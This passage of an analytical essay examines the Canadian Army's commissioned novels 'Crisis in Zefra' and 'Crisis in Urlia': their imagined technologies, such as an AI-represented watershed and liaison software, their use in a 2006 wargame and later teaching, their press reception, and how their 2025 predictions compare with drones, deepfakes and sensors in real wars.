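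Schroeder gives a good example of such a partner. Rumay's biggest clients are nonhuman, and one is the mudflats west of the city. With the city's approval, a radical ecological group scattered smart dust sensors throughout the watershed and connected them to an AI that represents the watershed's environmental interests. The group then registered the watershed as a legal entity, so in effect it owns itself. The city pays the watershed to purify water, which costs less than building more filtration plants, and the AI spends the money on things the ecosystem lacks, such as tick-eating birds.

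The mudflats give the city a way to respond that no chain of command would have had. But the city now wants them to process more of its grey water, the lightly used water from sinks and washing, and Rumay says the AI refuses because the health of the flats comes first. Schroeder explains in an endnote that the algorithm running the flats is dedicated to maximising their biodiversity. A human manager might accept a month of damage to a marsh to get a city through an epidemic, but an AI with only that aim has no reason to. The city can bargain with the AI, which is interested enough to pay Rumay for an upgrade of some kind, but that will take time. A military governor could seize the flats and make them take more water, but this could damage them if the AI has been protecting a real limit.

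The legal basis for the mudflats' rights is weaker than the endnotes imply. Schroeder credits Paraguay's 1992 constitution with recognising the rights of nature, but he was probably thinking of Ecuador's 2008 constitution. The American practice of giving corporations some of the rights of persons is a firmer precedent. The sensors are also vulnerable. In Zefra, the insurgents used a worm to make smart dust report that all was well, and an AI that monitors the marsh only through such sensors could be fooled the same way.

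### What the software does

A network can act faster than a committee only if something puts the right people in touch. In Urlia, AI assistants called "liaisons" do most of this. They appear as human figures and speak for an organisation. A firm called Pantheon supplies them to nearly every company and institution in the world. When Rumay heard that the Canadians were coming, he downloaded CHERT's liaison and told it about his interests and concerns, expecting nothing. On the morning of the visit, it contacted him and asked whether he would like to meet Desai. Desai then gives him a more secure version, along with liaisons for CHERT's partners.

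This is a believable way to save time, since software could track the worries of every business owner in a city of a million people, which no officer could do. But the liaison does not settle any disagreement. It gets Desai and Rumay into the same room, where she promptly offends him by hinting that he deals with criminals. He tells her that Pantheon should have told her that the gangs have their own laboratories.

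Relying on Pantheon also puts a single company at the centre of a network that is supposed to have many independent parts. If its service failed or was corrupted, the army, the aid agencies and the businesses could all lose contact at once. In Vanguard's interview with the team behind the 2040 study, Regan Reshke, the army's science adviser, warned more generally that modern systems depend on each other, so one failure can spread until a society cannot recover. His colleague Peter Gizewski expected organisations to become flatter and to draw on more of society, but added that the team was "not kidding ourselves in thinking this is all going to work beautifully".

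Schroeder takes the idea of drawing on society much further, writing that Urlia includes "a vision of a crowdsourced military that some might find downright shocking". Crowdsourcing means offering a task to a large, open group instead of assigning it to chosen people. Rumay has already bought bomb sniffers and pattern-matching software for his building to watch the street. In a mild version of crowdsourcing, an army could collect warnings from thousands of such buildings and check them against one another.

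Letting a crowd choose targets or use force is much riskier. Soldiers are subject to military law, and their commander knows who they are. A volunteer who joins through a network can leave the same way, or may have joined to help the other side. In Zefra, two of the young militiamen who attached themselves to Campbell's convoy opened fire on his squad. A larger crowd would give a commander more observers and more possible responses, but he would also have more people to vet and less time to vet them.

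The online nations and religions that Schroeder also mentions would make it harder to decide who belongs in the network. An online nation would be a political community whose members are connected online but don't share a territory. Some residents of Urlia might take advice from leaders who live on another continent and have never met the mayor. Shutting down the internet, a common step in a crackdown, would cut those residents off from their online nation. Vanguard's account of the 2040 project mentions rights to network access as one of the ideas behind the plot, and such a right would make martial law harder to impose.

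Desai could have met Rumay online, where so much already happens. Reshke told Vanguard that the virtual world would be the safest environment in 2040, because nobody can shoot an avatar. Lieutenant-Colonel Michael Rostek, who led the team, said that while working on Urlia they had considered dealing with residents through avatars or robots with human faces, but had decided that there must remain "an obvious human element". The meeting supports both points. Rumay is delighted that Desai has come in person, but his glasses have only just confirmed the rocket launcher when she pushes him down behind his desk.

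## How the books were used, received and borne out

The Canadian Army talked about *Crisis in Zefra* and kept using its name for years, but examples of the army doing anything differently because of the book are much harder to find.

### Inside the army

Soldiers would have heard of *Crisis in Zefra* mainly through the army's professional journal, the *Canadian Army Journal*. Volume 8.1 carried a notice of the book and an excerpt covering the last seconds before the rocket hits Campbell's vehicle. The same issue included an essay on army fiction by Andrew Godefroy, who called such stories "often the first step in bringing future army capabilities to fruition". His examples don't support this. He shows that officers liked Kenneth Macksey's *First Clash* and thought junior leaders should read it, but he names no weapon or way of fighting that began in a story. Godefroy was hardly neutral either,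 since he had coordinated the research behind *Zefra*. He was also the journal's managing editor by the time the essay appeared, though he noted that he had submitted it before taking the job.

The army doesn't seem to have published what readers said in the online forum that Colonel Simms promoted in the Canadian Army Journal.

The best record of use is from the late summer of 2006, when Simms's office spent five days in Kingston on a seminar wargame, an exercise in which people talk through their decisions in a set scenario. The proceedings from the Director General Land Capability Development list 68 participants. Almost half were civilians, including defence scientists, two foreign affairs officials and a police representative. Godefroy, Peter Gizewski and Regan Reshke, who had all been involved with *Zefra*, also took part.

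Simms wrote in the foreword that the work built on *Future Force* and *Crisis in Zefra*, but the scenario kept little of the novel except the name. The scenario's Zefra is a former French colony on an island. A minority called the Bongos rules it, and refugees from the Truscan majority flee across the border to Daloon.

The organisers wanted to know how to build a battle group, a force of roughly battalion size, for about 2015. They asked how much aviation it needed, whether it needed something like a tank, how it should work with civilian agencies, and how to train its junior leaders. They were also testing adaptive dispersed operations, in which small units spread out over a wide area and come together quickly when they need to fight. One team played the Canadian commanders, another played the armed factions and introduced unlucky events, and a third played everybody else, including aid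 agencies and the local public. Over three moves, the Canadians deployed, handled several crises at once and prepared for an election during a drought.

By the third move, assigned tasks had tied down two thirds of the battle group. The Canadian team proposed holding the election in stages because it couldn't protect the whole area on one day, and reported that the scenario had pushed its dispersed force to its limit. It concluded that better technology doesn't automatically justify smaller units, and that each unit must be able to manage on its own if the network fails temporarily. The team playing the enemy added that drones overhead might protect the soldiers but were unlikely to make residents feel safe.

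Major Monet learns much the same things at the end of the novel, so people may have remembered the story. But some of the same people worked on both the book and the game, and Canadian troops were fighting in Kandahar that summer, so officers had good reasons to reach these conclusions even if they hadn't read the novel.

The discussion of robots is the nearest thing to direct evidence of the book's influence. Fred Cameron, who headed the army's operational research team in Kingston, reported that "vivid imagery of the near future" had raised moral questions about autonomous systems, such as what an army should do if a driverless supply vehicle kills a local child, or if the machine is armed and has authority to start shooting. He proposed a study that would set out levels of autonomy and how much lethal force a machine might control at each. Cameron didn't say whether the imagery came from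 Schroeder's book, and at least part of the concern came from the news, since he said participants had recalled riots in Afghanistan after a US Army truck was in a traffic accident.

### The online game

The US Naval Postgraduate School in California later used the island version of Zefra for a long time. *Wargaming at the Naval Postgraduate School* (Appleget, Cameron and colleagues, 2016) includes a photograph of Cameron running a Zefra seminar wargame for students there. Students also play the game in an exercise on one of the school's course pages, *Practical Exercise 6*.

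Two versions of the scenario are online, and neither gives an author or a date of writing. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Head of the Zefra Association (Bongo)* is set in May 2020, as a coalition under British command is arriving. The player leads a Bongo militia that may fabricate evidence of a radioactive bomb and blame the Truscans. OpAnalytics.ca's *The Zefra Scenario* is set in April 2028, with the coalition under Australian command. It still describes the coalition's equipment as advanced "even for 2020", so somebody evidently updated an older text.

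Cameron probably brought the scenario to the Naval Postgraduate School, though this is an inference. According to the school's *Instructors*, he worked for Canada's defence department for 37 years, including a period with the army's future concepts team in Kingston, and became a guest lecturer at the school. He took part in the 2006 game, and the online versions keep its Bongos, Truscans and neighbouring Daloon. The only firm date is December 2016, by which time students were playing some version of the game.

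The 2028 version returns to Cameron's question about armed machines. In it, the coalition has landing craft with automatic machine guns. The person steering marks out a free-fire zone, and the guns then engage whatever the system classifies as an active target inside it. In Schroeder's novel, Sergeant Campbell has to release his patrol's heavier weapons himself, whereas here a human approves an area and the machine picks the targets. Students can debate this arrangement without knowing about Schroeder, and most of them have probably never heard of him.

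### Readers and the press

*Zefra* reached more civilian readers than planned. Schroeder had expected a "specialized and ultimately tiny audience". CBC television interviewed him about the book in January 2007, *Harper's Magazine* ran an excerpt that July, and the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* wrote about him. Given his Mennonite background, he found it ironic to become best known for a military project.

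The army ran out of copies, according to Gizmodo's *The Canadian Army Has Its Priorities In The Right Place*. That means little without figures for how many copies the army printed and how many recipients read them.

Gizmodo also repeated Lieutenant-Colonel Michael Rostek's remark to the Halifax *Chronicle Herald* that the planned sequel was "just part of marketing", a way to show people that the army was thinking about the future. He invited readers to have fun with it. A book can both advertise an army and make its officers think, but the two aims conflict when the plot calls for the army to do something terrible. No strikebot in *Zefra* kills the wrong person, which may have been Schroeder's own choice but suits marketing better than training.

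Andrew Liptak, an American writer who co-edited an anthology of military science fiction, praised *Zefra* as unlike American war fiction. Most other coverage focused on the commission rather than the book. Sustained criticism, friendly or hostile, is hard to find, although the army had asked for argument.

*Crisis in Urlia* drew much less notice. *Vanguard* ran its excerpt three years before the book came out, and Schroeder's account of the two commissions lists press coverage only for *Zefra*. By 2014 it was no longer very unusual for an army to hire a novelist, and it became less unusual afterwards. The US Marine Corps published a collection called *Science Fiction Futures* in 2016, and Britain's defence laboratory published *Stories from Tomorrow* in 2023. *Zefra* came before both, but that doesn't show that it influenced either.

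### Does fiction help an army think ahead?

The case for these books assumes that a story helps readers see how several trends affect each other, that this leads them to ask better questions, and that those questions change what the army studies or buys.

The evidence that stories show how trends interact comes mostly from Schroeder, who noticed while writing that cheap phones kept defeating expensive equipment. This is plausible, because a writer has to decide what happens when a crowd, a camera and a robot are all in the same street. But he learned it by writing, and someone who reads the finished story may take in the conclusion without working through the decisions behind it. The wargame may be better for this, since its players had to make the decisions themselves.

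The 2006 debate about driverless vehicles is an encouraging sign that *Zefra* prompted better questions, but there was nothing to compare it with. The army could have given one group of officers *Future Force* and another *Zefra*, then asked both to write down what worried them about 2025. The experiment would have been inexpensive, but there is no sign that anybody ran it.

The link to army decisions is the weakest, although Simms's foreword places *Zefra* in a sequence of work. His office followed *Future Force* and the novel with a paper on new concepts and then the wargame, and planned to finish in January 2007 with an official concept for land operations in 2015. A computer-assisted experiment in November 2006 was supposed to use the same island. However, its planners wanted to know whether dispersed units could deliver enough lethal and non-lethal force, and they took as given the network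 and the human side of the problem, the subjects on which the novel had most to offer.

In the 2006 game, the Canadian team pointed out that opponents could already scout with shop-bought toy planes and cameras, and said the Canadian Forces needed a way to keep them out of the sky. In 2024, Canada was still buying counter-drone equipment for its troops in Latvia as an urgent requirement. The officers had been right about the threat, but the army took about eighteen years to act on it at that scale.

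Stories may also make planning worse. In a 1983 paper on what they called the conjunction fallacy, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension and made it easier to imagine.

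A novel supplies reasons like this throughout. Each added detail may make the story feel more real, even though it lowers the chance that the whole story will happen. If a story depends on five independent developments, each with a 70% chance of happening, the chance of all five is about 17% (0.7⁵). If one of them instead has a 5% chance, as a nanotechnology weapon might, the total falls to about 1%.

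The developments in *Zefra* aren't really independent, since cheaper chips would help with drones, sensors and displays. That makes them more likely to all happen than if they were independent, but never more likely than the least likely one, so a story that depends on the weapon with a 5% chance can be at most 5% likely.

The army would reply that it offered *Zefra* as one of several possible futures, so its probability doesn't matter. I think that is mostly right about the discussion questions.

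An officer can learn from asking who should release a weapons lock even if no army ever fits one. This reasoning applies less well to decisions about equipment, because money spent preparing for Zefra can't be spent preparing for other futures. One sensible check is whether a lesson holds in more than one scenario. The need for units to cope without headquarters came up both in Schroeder's African city and on the wargame's island. This is only weak support for the lesson, because the same office produced both.

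### Zefra's 2025 and the real one

Schroeder and the army picked technologies that were already in development in 2005, so when one of them exists in 2025, this mostly shows that engineers continued their work. The more interesting comparison is between how people use the technologies in the story and how they came to use them in real life.

Schroeder's clearest success was predicting that small, cheap drones would threaten well-equipped troops. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian systems. But Schroeder's insurgents save their drones for one attack with an exotic cargo, whereas both sides in Ukraine constantly use them with ordinary explosives. The wargame's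 players, who worried about toy planes, were arguably closer to what happened.

Schroeder also saw how helpless drones can be when they lose contact with the people in charge of them. Jamming has caused the same problem in Ukraine, and one solution is software that steers the drone over the last stretch after a human has chosen the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that this guidance could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The software is still far less autonomous than a strikebot, which plans its own assaults.

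The prediction of faked video has held up very well. Nouria fakes a massacre with a computer game, and in 2022 the makers of the military game *Arma 3* warned the public that people were passing off its footage as real combat. By the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, forgers could generate scenes with AI instead. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, found that the three most popular fakes had more than 100 million views between them. A modern forger wouldn't need to reuse faces as Nouria did, but the correction still comes after the outrage, which is the main problem for analysts.

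Smart dust has mostly not come into use as imagined. The Berkeley research behind it led to a company, Dust Networks, whose wireless sensors were used in factories and other industrial sites, but armies do not scatter tiny computers over cities. Ukraine got something like the intended result by cruder means, using microphones on poles. General James Hecker of the US Air Force said in 2024 that Ukraine was tracking drones with nearly 10,000 of these acoustic sensors, which cost about $400 to $500 each.

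Soldiers' augmented-reality displays, which Campbell's squad wears as casually as helmets, are late. The US Army agreed in 2021 to spend up to about $22 billion on Microsoft headsets, but testers complained of headaches and nausea. These side effects account for some of the delay, and the footnotes in *Zefra* could hardly have covered them. The defence company Anduril took over the programme in 2025, and the army was paying for new prototypes that autumn.

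The nanotechnology weapon was not borne out. There is no public record of anyone using a device like Nouria's by 2025. An insurgent might not bother with one if a cheap drone and a grenade are enough, as the war in Ukraine suggests they are.

The army was most wrong about the kind of war to expect. In his foreword to the wargame, Simms wrote that irregular fighting would eclipse the prospect of wars with "large force on force exchanges", and *Zefra* rests on the same assumption. In the real 2025, Russia and Ukraine were fighting along a front of about a thousand kilometres. Canada's largest overseas deployment was in Latvia, where its soldiers were preparing to help stop any Russian invasion.
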